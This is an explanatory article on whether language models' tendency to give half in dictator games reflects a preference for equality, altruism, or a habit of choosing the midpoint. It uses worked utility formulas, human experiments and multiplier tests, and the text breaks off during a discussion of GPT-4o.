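# Default-to-the-centre choices in language models and how they can pass for a preference for equality

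## Why an even split is ambiguous

Economists measure generosity with laboratory games in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Since about 2023, researchers have put the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many of the models give away half. These models may favour equal outcomes, or they may have a habit of answering with the middle of whatever range the question allows, a *default to the centre*. In the usual form of the game, both explanations predict an even split.

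### The games and the finding

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, starts with a sum of money (the endowment) and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a division, and if the second rejects it, both get nothing. If both care only about money, the second player accepts any offer above zero, and the first, expecting this, offers the smallest amount possible.

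People behave differently in both games. In ultimatum experiments, proposers offer around 40% on average and responders often reject offers below 20%, according to the summary in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026). The usual benchmark for the dictator game is *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis covering 25 years of experiments. It found an average gift of about 28% of the endowment, which *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses as its human baseline.

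Average giving in dictator games hides a good deal of variety. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) describe one experiment in which roughly 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave exactly half and the rest fell in between. In another, about 40% gave nothing and 40% gave half. Plenty of people therefore give half too, but many language models are unusual in how uniformly they do it.

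Einwiller and colleagues ran the dictator game on eight models: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral wordings and posed each ten times. They also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the amount, and the unit, which in some versions was litres of water or kilograms of rice. Most of the models centred on an even split throughout, and DeepSeek and Claude rarely gave anything else. When the others did, they usually gave more than half, though Qwen tended to give less.

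Not every model favours an even split. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most favoured offers close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tended towards zero. Polachek and colleagues also tested ten models and found that DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing as dictator. Their ten included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. None of the three studies covers a model released in 2026.

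### One number with three descriptions

Suppose the endowment is $100 and the dictator may give any amount from $0 to $100. The midpoint of the permitted range is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, and half of the endowment is 100 / 2 = 50. The gift *g* that leaves both players with the same final amount solves 100 − *g* = *g*, so it is also 50. A model that answers 50 may have used any of these three calculations.

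For any endowment *E*, with gifts allowed from 0 to *E*, the midpoint, the half and the equalising gift all equal *E*/2. Varying the stakes moves all three together, so an experimenter learns less from doing so than it might seem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used pots of $5 to $15 and allowed any whole-dollar gift up to the full pot. With $6 to divide, all three numbers are $3, and with $14 they are $7. The basic prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for a single integer out of $100, as in the worked example above. Cook and colleagues had models state a proportion between 0 and 1, so all three numbers were 0.5.

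If a model still splits the money evenly when the currency, amount and phrasing change, its answer is stable. That stability doesn't show that the recipient's payoff influenced the split, because a model that always chose the middle option would be just as stable.

### Preferences that lead to half

In this literature, "preference" describes a pattern of choices and implies nothing about feelings or desires. Under the theory of revealed preference, if someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can write down a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the person always chooses the available outcome with the highest score. Cook and colleagues apply this method to language models while stating that "LLMs don't actually want anything". Saying that a model has a preference for equality therefore means that a formula with a term for equality predicts its choices, including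 its choices in games it has not yet been given.

The standard formula of this kind comes from Fehr and Schmidt. For two players, where *x* is the chooser's own payoff and *y* the other player's, it reads:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, the chooser likes money and dislikes a gap between the payoffs in either direction. The number α (alpha) measures how much the chooser dislikes each dollar of being behind the other player, and β (beta) measures how much they dislike each dollar of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. They think a β of 1 is implausible because a person would then throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar.

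In the $100 dictator game, each dollar given, up to a gift of 50, costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the lead by two, so utility in the formula changes by 2β − 1 per dollar. With β = 0.6, keeping everything scores 40, giving 25 scores 45 and giving 50 scores 50, so the dictator gives half. With β = 0.4, the same three gifts score 60, 55 and 50, so the dictator keeps everything. Past 50, the dictator is both poorer and behind, so no value of β leads to a larger gift. The formula therefore predicts a gift of half or nothing, depending on which side of 0.5 β falls. Fehr and Schmidt concede that human data clearly refute this, since many people give something in between, and they suggest fixing it with a curved penalty for being ahead.

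A language model that gives 50 every time fits the linear formula better than people do, but this is rather weak evidence for inequality aversion. The 50s show only that β, if it describes the model at all, exceeds 0.5. A midpoint agent, which always picks the middle of the range, would give the same answers, and anyone who fitted the formula to them would report the same high β.

Altruism, a different preference, can also lead to an even split. An altruist here values the recipient's payoff itself and is indifferent to the gap between the two payoffs. One simple version scores an outcome as ln(*x*) + *w* · ln(*y*), where *w* is the weight on the other player's payoff and the logarithms make each extra dollar matter less to someone who already has many. The score is highest when the altruist gives a share *w*/(1 + *w*) of the endowment. A weight of 1 gives exactly half, and a weight of about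 0.39 gives the human average of 28%.

A purely selfish player would give nothing in the dictator game, but may well offer 40 or 50 in the ultimatum game for fear of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that some models made very generous ultimatum offers that looked altruistic but reflected the risk that the other side would refuse. The dictator game removes that motive, so it is better for studying generosity, but a model could still split the money evenly because it defaults to the centre.

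### Defaults that lead to half

A model can reach 50 without weighing payoffs at all, and there are at least three ways to do so.

A model that gives away 50 out of 100 may be picking the middle of the answer range. If so, only the lowest and highest permitted answers matter, and the model would presumably also answer 50 to a question about something other than money. The permitted range affects human giving too. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and found that people give less when they may also take money from the other player. A pull towards the middle would produce this result, because extending the range below zero lowers its midpoint. But the option to take also changes what a selfish choice looks like, which could explain the result as well.

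A model may also halve the endowment because the prompt asks it to divide a sum, and halving is the most familiar way to divide something between two parties. This habit doesn't depend on the limits on the answer. If the rules capped gifts at 60, half of the endowment would still be 50, but the middle of the range would drop to 30.

A model may also split evenly because it has learned a social rule, "share evenly". People do have this rule. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how socially appropriate various gifts were. Ratings rose with the size of the gift up to the even split and fell beyond it, and the even split was rated highest whether the dictator was a human or a language model. Developers train models on human text and then on human approval of their answers, so a model has ample opportunity to learn such a rule. Cook and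 colleagues suspect that the second stage tilts models towards socially desirable answers, and Polachek and colleagues offer a similar conjecture. Einwiller and colleagues list fairness as a "safe or normative answer" among several explanations that they could not isolate.

Some of the models' own explanations also support this reading. Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, offered 40% in Cook and colleagues' dictator game and explained that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". Acceptance was irrelevant, because in this version of the game the dictator kept the whole pot if the recipient refused. The answer looks like a convention carried over from the ultimatum game, although a model's explanation of its choice is poor evidence of how it made that choice.

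*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) provides better evidence. Its experiments had pairs of model-driven agents negotiate over resources for projects with different needs, so an unequal split could leave the pair better off jointly. Both agents still requested identical quantities in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in an outcome worse than the best available. The paper calls this "perfunctory fairness". Claude Sonnet 4.5 split evenly most often (15.9% of rounds), followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash (12.7%) and GPT-5 Mini (10.7%). The agents did something else in most rounds, so even splitting is a tendency they can override.

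The social rule of sharing evenly is harder to classify than the other two habits. Choosing the middle of a scale has nothing to do with fairness, but sharing evenly is a norm of fairness. Two friends who halve every restaurant bill without checking who ordered what are being fair in an ordinary sense, even though they haven't calculated anything. The rule governs shares of the pot, and it equalises what people end up with only when equal shares happen to do that. Whether it amounts to a preference for equality therefore depends on whether one means equal shares or equal outcomes. The rule is enough to predict whether a model will respect human conventions in routine cases, but not to predict that it will seek equal outcomes in a task with unfamiliar payoffs. The Fehr–Schmidt formula, whose terms contain only payoffs, describes a chooser that would seek equal outcomes there.

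The rule can also be conditional. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants had 30 cents to share with a person whose earlier conduct the paper labels either "Bayesian" or "Egalitarian". GPT-4o's median gift was 15 cents in both cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 15 cents to the egalitarian every time and nothing to the Bayesian, and the human medians were also 15 and 0. A habit of choosing the middle of the range would not produce those zeros, so Claude's 15 reflected more than that habit. Claude could still have been following a rule such as "share evenly with people who have behaved well".

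### Payoff sensitivity

In that experiment, Claude's choice changed with the recipient's character, while the money at stake for each player stayed the same. Separating a preference over outcomes from the defaults requires changing the payoffs. *Payoff sensitivity* is how much a choice changes when its consequences for the players change but the form of the question does not. The endowment, the permitted range and the wording stay fixed, except for the words that state the new consequences.

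Suppose the dictator still has $100 and can give any amount from 0 to 100, but the recipient now gets $3 for each dollar given. The midpoint and half of the endowment are still 50, and "share evenly" still suggests 50. The equal-payoff transfer falls to 25, which leaves both players with $75. No inequality-averse dictator would give more than that, whatever the value of β, because each further dollar makes the dictator poorer and widens the gap. If the gift drops from 50 to 25, it has changed exactly as inequality aversion requires. If it stays at 50, its payoff sensitivity is zero, and the recipient ends up with $150 while the dictator keeps $50.

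There are two reasons to be cautious about a zero. First, the model may have failed to do the sum, which is a real possibility for a small model told to output only a single integer. Second, a zero is stronger evidence against inequality aversion than against altruism. The altruist with the logarithmic formula and a weight of 1 gives 50 at any multiplier, because tripling the recipient's payoff only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the best gift doesn't change. Other altruists do respond to the multiplier. One who adds half of the recipient's payoff to their own would give nothing in the ordinary game and the entire $100 when gifts are tripled.

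## The even split as a rule of thumb in people

Some people also give half when the experimenter multiplies the gift. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) paired up 308 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person started with 10 cents and chose how much to transfer to their partner, and the experimenters multiplied each transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Participants made one decision at one multiplier, without knowing what their partner would do. Another 140 people could not take part because they answered questions about the payoffs incorrectly.

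Nearly everyone chose one of three amounts. Across all multipliers, 52.3% transferred everything, 22.4% transferred nothing and 19.2% transferred exactly half. At higher multipliers, more people gave everything and fewer gave nothing, but the share giving half did not change significantly.

That last result is less solid than it sounds, because only about 59 people gave half, spread over five multipliers. In the fitted estimate, the odds of giving half fall by about a third between a multiplier of 2 and a multiplier of 10, but the sample is too small to distinguish such a drop from chance. Each person also faced only one multiplier, so the experiment can't show whether any individual would keep giving half as the multiplier rose.

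### Why half needs explaining

In this game both players give, so the transfer that makes their payoffs equal depends on what the partner gives. If one player gives *g*, the other gives *h* and the multiplier is *k*, their payoffs are 10 − *g* + *kh* and 10 − *h* + *kg*. These are equal whenever *g* = *h*, whatever the multiplier. A player who dislikes inequality should therefore give whatever they expect their partner to give. Giving five cents leads to equal payoffs if the partner also gives five, but if the partner gives nothing and the multiplier is 4, the giver ends up with 5 cents and the partner with 30.

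Rand told the Yale Daily News that people who consistently give half "are making a mistake", which seems too harsh on anyone who expected their partner to give half as well. The paper's argument is more careful. People's expectations about a stranger should vary, so inequality-averse players should choose a wide range of gifts, but the gifts clustered at exactly half. Capraro and colleagues attribute this to heuristics, simple rules that usually work and that people apply without adjusting them to each case.

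The participants' explanations point to more than one such rule. Of the people who gave half, 24% said they wanted to be fair and 15% expected their partner to do the same. Another 22% were unsure what their partner would do and hedged, and 16% described half as a compromise between selfishness and generosity. Hedging and compromise are reasons to choose the middle of a scale, and together they were more common than fairness. These percentages are only a rough guide, because there were so few people and they explained their decisions afterwards.

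People can also follow a rule of thumb while caring about the other player. In Capraro and colleagues' view, people have social preferences and use heuristics to act on them. Someone might want a fair result, assume that giving half will produce it and never check. The share they gave would not change with the payoffs, even though they cared about the outcome.

### Equal shares as a shortcut

The psychologist David Messick proposed in 1993 that people use equal division as a heuristic when they have to share resources, responsibilities or liabilities. The rule is easy to apply because it requires only a count of the people involved and no information about who needs or deserves what. *Social Decision Heuristics, Role Schemas, and the Consumption of Shared Resources* tested the idea on groups drawing on a common resource, and about 70–75% of participants requested an equal share. But participants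 labelled "supervisor" tended to take significantly more, even though the experimenters had assigned the label arbitrarily.

*Biases in choices about fairness* points out that researchers who write about an "equality heuristic" have mostly meant a moral commitment to equal outcomes, whereas "heuristic" traditionally means a time-saving approximation. A multiplier that made each unit worth more to one recipient than to another would distinguish the two, since only someone committed to equal outcomes would have a reason to recalculate the split.

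Investors follow a similar rule even when there is nobody to be fair to. Under the 1/*n* rule, a saver divides their money equally among the *n* funds available, whatever the funds contain. The saver therefore ends up with 20% in shares if their pension plan offers one share fund and four bond funds, but 80% if it offers four share funds and one bond fund.

*Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) reviews the evidence for this habit. Benartzi and Thaler found in 2001 that some people spread their retirement contributions evenly regardless of the mix of funds on offer. Huberman and Jiang found in 2006 that savers tend to pick a few funds and divide their money evenly among them, though less so when they use more funds. In experiments by Baltussen and Post, participants discarded the assets that looked unattractive and split the money equally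 among the rest, even when a clearly better allocation was available. Harry Markowitz, whose mathematical portfolio theory recommends a more sophisticated approach, split his own retirement contributions evenly between bonds and equities, explaining, "My intention was to minimize my future regret."

De Giorgi and Mahmoud also show that a utility function can represent the 1/*n* rule. This requires that the investor likes mixtures and is indifferent to swapping the labels on the options. The mathematics comes from the measurement of income inequality, and the paper defines the rule as "a preference for equality over inequality", but the equality is between portfolio weights, not people. As with the midpoint agent, a formula that gives equality a higher value can describe a habit that has nothing to do with fairness.

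### Letting the dictator take money

If people give because they want equal outcomes, adding options they don't want should not change what they do. List (2007) tested this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* with students at the University of Maryland. Each player received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the ordinary version, the dictator could give away any part of the extra $5 in 50-cent steps. Other versions also let the dictator take money from the other player, and in one of those the players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

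| Version | Dictators | Permitted range | Midpoint | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | $0 to $5 | $2.50 | 71% | $1.33 |
| May take $1 | 46 | −$1 to $5 | $2.00 | 35% | $0.33 |
| May take up to $5 | 50 | −$5 to $5 | $0 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| May take up to $5, earned money | 47 | −$5 to $5 | $0 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The equal-payoff transfer is $2.50 in every version, because the dictator always starts with $10 and the other player with $5. A stable preference for equality would have kept the share of dictators who gave anything near 71%, but the share fell to 35% when dictators could take $1 and to 10% when they could take $5. This drop is more informative than the lower averages, which alone are compatible with theories of inequality aversion, since a selfish dictator who gives nothing in the ordinary game will take money when the rules allow it.

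A pull towards the middle of the range doesn't explain these results by itself either. Between the first version and the third, the midpoint fell by $2.50 while the average transfer fell by $3.81. In the third version the midpoint was zero, yet the median dictator took $4.50. When the players had earned their money, the range was the same but 66% of dictators neither gave nor took. Zero was the midpoint, but it also left everyone with what they had earned.

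List suggests that the range of options changes which social norm people think applies, because giving nothing looks restrained when the dictator could have taken $5. Anyone who changes the range to test a language model has to allow for the same effect.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take could reverse people's generosity. Bardsley is more sceptical, and thinks the data favour treating gifts in the dictator game as an artefact of the experiment. Participants who receive money and an invitation to pass some on may guess that the experimenter expects a gift. According to List, an earlier version of this work included a game in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. People who simply picked the middle of that range would still have given 2.5 units.

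### Removing the exact even split

Güth, Huck and Müller (2001), in *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, used a mini ultimatum game, in which the proposer chooses between a small number of fixed divisions. When they replaced the exactly equal division with one that slightly favoured either the proposer or the responder, proposers made fair offers significantly less often.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula explains at most part of this. Ignoring the risk of rejection, suppose a proposer with a β of 0.6 can offer either an 80/20 division of $100 or an even one. The 80/20 division scores 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44, and the even one scores 50. If 51/49 in the proposer's favour replaces the even division, it scores 49.8, so the proposer should still choose it over 80/20. But a 49/51 division puts the proposer behind, and with an α of 4 it scores 49 − 4 × 2 = 41, so the proposer should choose 80/20.

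Later evidence casts doubt on the special status of the exact even split in bargaining. If people abandon 51/49 as readily as 49/51, the even split must have some appeal of its own, as a focal point would. *The Relevance of Relative Position in Ultimatum Games* tested this explanation with an online attempt to replicate the 2001 result and a second experiment with forty mini ultimatum games, designed to detect whether the even split or any other division stood out. The data did not support a focal-point explanation, but they fitted one based on relative position, meaning who is ahead of whom. People expected proposers to act selfishly when the unselfish offer would reverse the players' initial ranking.

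### People who respond to the price of giving

There is also good evidence that many people adjust their gifts to the payoffs. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had dictators repeatedly divide tokens whose value to each player varied. This changed the price of giving, which is the amount a dictator gives up for each dollar the other player receives. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests whether someone's choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function. Nearly all participants passed or came very close.

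Andreoni and Miller then sorted people by the utility function closest to their choices. A little under half were closest to pure selfishness, about 30% to equalising the two payoffs, and about 22% to maximising the total by leaving the tokens with whichever player gained more from them. Fewer than half of the participants matched one of these types exactly, but the equalising group did roughly what inequality aversion predicts. They gave up fewer tokens when each token was worth more to the recipient, as in the example where the gift falls from 50 to 25 when the experimenter triples it.

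The mean transfer among Capraro and colleagues' participants also rose, by about 2 cents out of 10, as the multiplier went from 2 to 10, because more people gave everything. That pattern fits a concern for the total payoff better than a concern for equality.

The difference in design may explain why rules of thumb are more visible in one experiment than in the other. Andreoni and Miller's dictators made a series of choices and saw the token values change from one to the next, which probably encouraged them to calculate. Capraro and colleagues' participants saw a single multiplier and had nothing to compare it with. People seem capable of both calculating and following a rule of thumb, so a person's even split in a single game is weak evidence of how they would treat a new set of payoffs.

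### What people expect when a language model divides the money

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* found that people also approve most of the even split, whether a person or a language model makes the decision. Its 1,153 UK participants rated every whole-pound division of £10 from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. Half judged a human dictator, and half judged a language model to which a person had delegated the choice, though no model actually divided any money.

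However, participants rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when the language model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was largest for a gift of £4, at 0.21, and nearly as large for the even split, at 0.20. It shrank for the most generous gifts and was not statistically significant from £8 upwards.

In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject various offers in an ultimatum game. They considered it more acceptable to reject a generous offer, of 60% or more, when a language model had made it on someone's behalf than when a human had. For offers below half, their ratings did not differ significantly between models and humans.

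A developer who trained a model to match these norms would therefore push it towards the middle from both sides. But the experiments didn't multiply the money given, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people approved of equal shares or equal outcomes, or what they would want from a model if the recipient got three pounds for each pound given.

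## ChatGPT when each gift is multiplied

In *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) had GPT-3.5 and the more advanced GPT-4o play the giver in dictator games where a multiplier scaled each gift before it reached the recipient. They concluded that GPT-3.5 gave half because half is a focal point, an answer that stands out, and not out of fairness. They found that altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than inequality aversion did.

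### Why GPT-3.5 looked fair

The experiment with multiplied gifts was meant to explain the even splits reported in *Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024). Brookins and DeBacker wanted to measure an AI system's "fundamental preferences over fairness and cooperation", so they had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma and compared its choices with those of people in laboratory experiments. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its endowment. Brookins and DeBacker interpreted this as a tendency towards fairness, stronger than that of human participants.

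In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with about 37% for people and the 50% expected from random choice. Because the game has no middle option, this result is some evidence that GPT-3.5 leaned towards generous behaviour. It is little evidence of a preference for equality, though, because two players who both defect end up exactly as equal as two who both cooperate.

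The dictator game is relevant to equality, but with ordinary one-for-one gifts it can't distinguish a preference for equality from a default to the midpoint. An agent that simply chose the midpoint would also have looked fairer than people, who give less than half on average.

Brookins and DeBacker ran their games between 9 and 20 June 2023 and published their code and data. But OpenAI was updating the model continuously at the time, so someone who used it later under the same name may have had a slightly different model. Dodivers and Rafaï repeated the original game as well as adding the multiplier. Otherwise, a change in the model could have been mistaken for an effect of the multiplier.

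### How an inequality-averse dictator responds

Suppose the dictator starts with *E* and gives *g*, and the recipient gets *m* dollars for each dollar given. The dictator ends up with *E* − *g* and the recipient with *mg*. Setting the two equal gives the equal-payoff transfer:

g = E / (1 + m)

Whether an inequality-averse dictator gives that much depends on β, which in Fehr and Schmidt's formula is how much the dictator dislikes each dollar of being ahead. Up to the equal-payoff transfer, each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar and gives the recipient *m*, so the lead narrows by 1 + *m* dollars. The dictator's score in the formula therefore changes by β(1 + *m*) − 1 per dollar. If β is greater than 1/(1 + *m*), each of these dollars raises the score and the dictator gives exactly the equal-payoff transfer, but if β is smaller, the dictator gives nothing. As in the ordinary game,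 an inequality-averse dictator never gives more than the equal-payoff transfer.

With an endowment of $100, four illustrative multipliers lead to these numbers:

| Multiplier | Equal-payoff transfer | Each player ends up with | Dictator gives it if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $80 | $20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | $33.30 | $66.70 | 0.33 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | 0.20 |

The last column shows how an inequality-averse dictator can look like an altruist. At a multiplier of 0.25, the dictator has to give up $80 to reach equality, and the recipient receives only $20. At a multiplier of 4, a $20 gift is enough. Someone with a β of 0.3 therefore gives nothing at the three lower multipliers and $20 at the highest. Their gifts rise with the multiplier, even though they care only about their own money and the gap between the two payoffs.

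This complication disappears for a model that gives half in the ordinary game. If the formula describes such a model at all, the model's β must exceed 0.5, which is high enough that it must also equalise payoffs at multipliers of 2 and 4, by giving about 33 and 20 respectively. At a multiplier of 0.25 the prediction depends on β, and the model should give 80 if its β is above 0.8 and nothing if it is below.

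Multipliers above 1 also give the better test if the formula is curved. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), which models people's behaviour in ultimatum games, avoids linear utility partly because it would restrict gifts in the ordinary dictator game to nothing or half. One way to curve the formula is to replace each payoff with its logarithm. The dictator then gives a share β of the endowment or the amount that equalises the payoffs, whichever is smaller. With a β of 0.5, the gifts at multipliers of 0.25, 1, 2 and 4 are 50, 50, 33 and 20. A model that gives 50 at both 0.25 and 1 could therefore still be averse to inequality, but one that also gives 50 at 2 or 4 is giving more than it needs to equalise the payoffs.

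Going past that point sharply lowers the score in the original formula. For a dictator who dislikes being ahead and being behind equally (α = β = 0.6), with a multiplier of 4, giving $20 scores 80 and keeping everything scores 40. Giving half leaves the dictator with $50 and the recipient with $200, which scores −40. Because Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, giving half always scores worse than giving nothing when the multiplier is 2 or more.

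### How an altruist responds

The gift predicted for an altruist depends on the utility function the modeller chooses. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) points out that if utility is just a weighted sum of the two payoffs, an altruist gives either everything or nothing. To get gifts in between, the modeller has to add something, such as a penalty for the gap between the payoffs or a diminishing value for each further dollar. The paper concludes that inferring altruism from giving alone is unreliable, because the answer depends on what the modeller added.

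Economists often use a formula that covers a whole family of curved preferences. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), a study of MBA students, describes it as having one parameter for the weight on the dictator's own payoff and another, ρ (rho), for the trade-off between equality and efficiency, meaning a larger total. It is known as the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". When both players' payoffs have the same weight, it scores an outcome as:

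U = (x^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *x* is the dictator's payoff and *y* the recipient's, as before, and ρ is below 1. Maximising the score gives the best gift:

g = E · m^s / (1 + m^s), where s = ρ / (1 − ρ)

In the ordinary game *m* is 1, and the dictator gives half for any value of ρ. Otherwise, ρ determines whether the gift rises or falls as *m* increases. If ρ is 0.5, then *s* is 1 and the dictator gives 20, 50, 67 and 80 at multipliers of 0.25, 1, 2 and 4. If ρ is −1, the gifts fall from 67 to 50, 41 and 33. As ρ becomes more negative, they approach the equal-payoff transfers of 80, 50, 33 and 20.

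The formula becomes the logarithmic altruism described earlier when ρ is zero, between the rising and falling patterns, and the gift is then 50 at every multiplier. A midpoint agent and this kind of altruist would therefore both produce a flat line at half.

When researchers fit this formula to people, the estimates of ρ can partly reflect self-interest. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* notes that this happened in an earlier dictator study, where 78% of the Yale Law School students put clearly more weight on their own income than on the other person's. The MBA study avoids this problem by having participants divide money between two other people. In one condition, each dollar taken from the winner gives the loser only 50 cents, a multiplier of 0.5.

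A language model that gives half in the ordinary game is easier to study in this respect, because the fitted weights on the two payoffs must be equal. But the model never keeps any money, and it isn't obvious what "your own payoff" should mean for a model. Having it divide money between two other people would also avoid this problem.

### The predictions beside the verdicts

The next table lists the predictions for a $100 endowment alongside Dodivers and Rafaï's verdicts. Each verdict applies to the explanation as a whole, not just to the version in that row. The multipliers are again illustrative.

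| Explanation | Version | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default to the centre | Always half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Favoured for GPT-3.5 |
| Inequality aversion | Linear, β = 0.9 | 80 | 50 | 33 | 20 | Favoured for neither |
| Inequality aversion | Linear, β = 0.6 | 0 | 50 | 33 | 20 | Favoured for neither |
| Altruism | CES, ρ = 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 67 | 80 | Favoured for GPT-4o |
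| Altruism | Logarithmic (ρ = 0) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Favoured for GPT-4o |
| Altruism | Maximises the total | 0 | Any | 100 | 100 | Favoured for GPT-4o |

Every row allows a gift of 50 when the multiplier is 1, as in the ordinary game, so Brookins and DeBacker couldn't have settled the matter with that game. Dodivers and Rafaï draw the same lesson for other experiments on language models, and recommend that researchers explore the "parameter space", the range of settings a game can have, before attributing a preference to a model.

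### How much the verdict on GPT-3.5 rules out

If GPT-3.5 kept giving about half as the multiplier changed, as the focal-point verdict implies, a concern for equal outcomes is a poor explanation. A $50 gift leaves the recipient with four times as much as the dictator when the multiplier is 4, and the dictator with four times as much as the recipient when it is 0.25. A chooser who cared about the gap would have reason to give less than $50 in the first case and more in the second.

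The gifts may still have had something to do with fairness. A model that had learned to "share the pot evenly" would give 50 at every multiplier, but so would one that picked the middle of the permitted range or halved any sum it was told to divide. Multiplying the gift can distinguish these three rules from inequality aversion, but not from one another.

The experiment therefore suggests only that GPT-3.5 was not trying to equalise payoffs. It may well have been following a convention about equal shares, so the conclusion "focal point rather than fairness" is too broad.

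The logarithmic altruist is a less serious rival, although it makes the same predictions as a default. It gives exactly half at every multiplier only if it weights the two payoffs equally and ρ is exactly zero. If ρ were 0.1, the gift would be about 46 at a multiplier of 0.25 and 54 at a multiplier of 4. An altruistic model would therefore need equal weights and a ρ of exactly zero to answer 50 every time, while a midpoint agent would do so without any such coincidence. A gentle slope from 46 to 54 would not fit a midpoint agent, so anyone repeating the experiment should look for such a slope before calling the answers flat.

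Averages can mislead here too, so individual answers are needed to tell whether a model settles on half. A model that gave everything in half of its runs and nothing in the other half would have a mean gift of 50, and so would one that picked amounts at random. *Inferring Hidden Motives* notes that models of giving usually include a rule under which the chooser picks better options more often but not always. A chooser who followed such a rule but was almost indifferent between the options would spread their gifts over the whole range and also average about 50.

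### Equal payoffs and bad arithmetic

A model might favour equal payoffs and still fail to find the gift that produces them. In the ordinary game it only has to halve 100. With a multiplier of 2 it has to solve 100 − *g* = 2*g*, and some prompts don't let it write out its working. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, for example, instructs the model to output only an integer in the multiplied game.

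A model that uses the multiplier but gets the arithmetic wrong should still give different answers when the multiplier changes. An answer that stays at 50 suggests that the model didn't use the multiplier at all. An arithmetic error is therefore unlikely to explain answers that never change, but the model could still be defaulting to half because the calculation is too hard.

Whether a model failed at the arithmetic or never attempted it may not matter much to someone who wants to know what it will do with real money. If it splits a budget equally among projects with different returns, the outcomes will be unequal either way. But the distinction matters for the remedy, because room to reason or a calculator would help a model that can't do the sum but not one that follows a rule about equal shares. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask the model separately which gift would leave both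 players with the same amount.

An arithmetic error could also make GPT-4o look altruistic. If a model tries to equalise the payoffs but applies the multiplier to the wrong player, it solves *m*(100 − *g*) = *g* instead of 100 − *g* = *mg*, and its gifts at the four multipliers are 20, 50, 67 and 80. An altruist with a ρ of 0.5 gives exactly the same amounts, so more precise data on the gifts would not help to distinguish this mistake from generosity. GPT-4o can solve an equation this simple when it has room to work, so the mistake is probably not the main explanation, but the possibility is a reason to check the model's understanding of the payoffs before interpreting gifts that rise with the multiplier.

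### How altruistic GPT-4o was

Altruism explained GPT-4o's gifts better than inequality aversion did, but that is not a very demanding standard for a model that gives half in the ordinary game. Inequality aversion requires gifts to fall steeply at multipliers above 1, so altruism may fit better whenever gifts rise or stay level. Presumably GPT-4o's gifts did vary with the multiplier, since otherwise the focal-point explanation would have fitted them as well as it fitted GPT-3.5's.

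The prompt itself can also lead a model to give more when gifts are multiplied. Telling a model that the recipient will get four dollars for every dollar given draws attention to how much good a gift would do, and the model may take this as a hint about the expected answer, much as Bardsley suspected human participants of doing. Economists have also published many experiments in which they triple a transfer and then discuss how much better off everyone would be if people sent more. A model that has read about those experiments could have learned to give more when gifts are multiplied without placing any general value on the recipient's payoff.

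Evidence from a different kind of game makes the altruistic reading more plausible. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), in a revised version that includes GPT-4o, gave four models a set of dictator games that Charness and Rabin designed for people in 2002. The dictator chooses between two fixed allocations, so there is no midpoint. For example, both options might give the dictator $50, while the recipient gets $50 in one and $90 in the other. An inequality-averse dictator prefers the equal allocation, while an altruist prefers to give the recipient $90, since the larger gift costs the dictator nothing.

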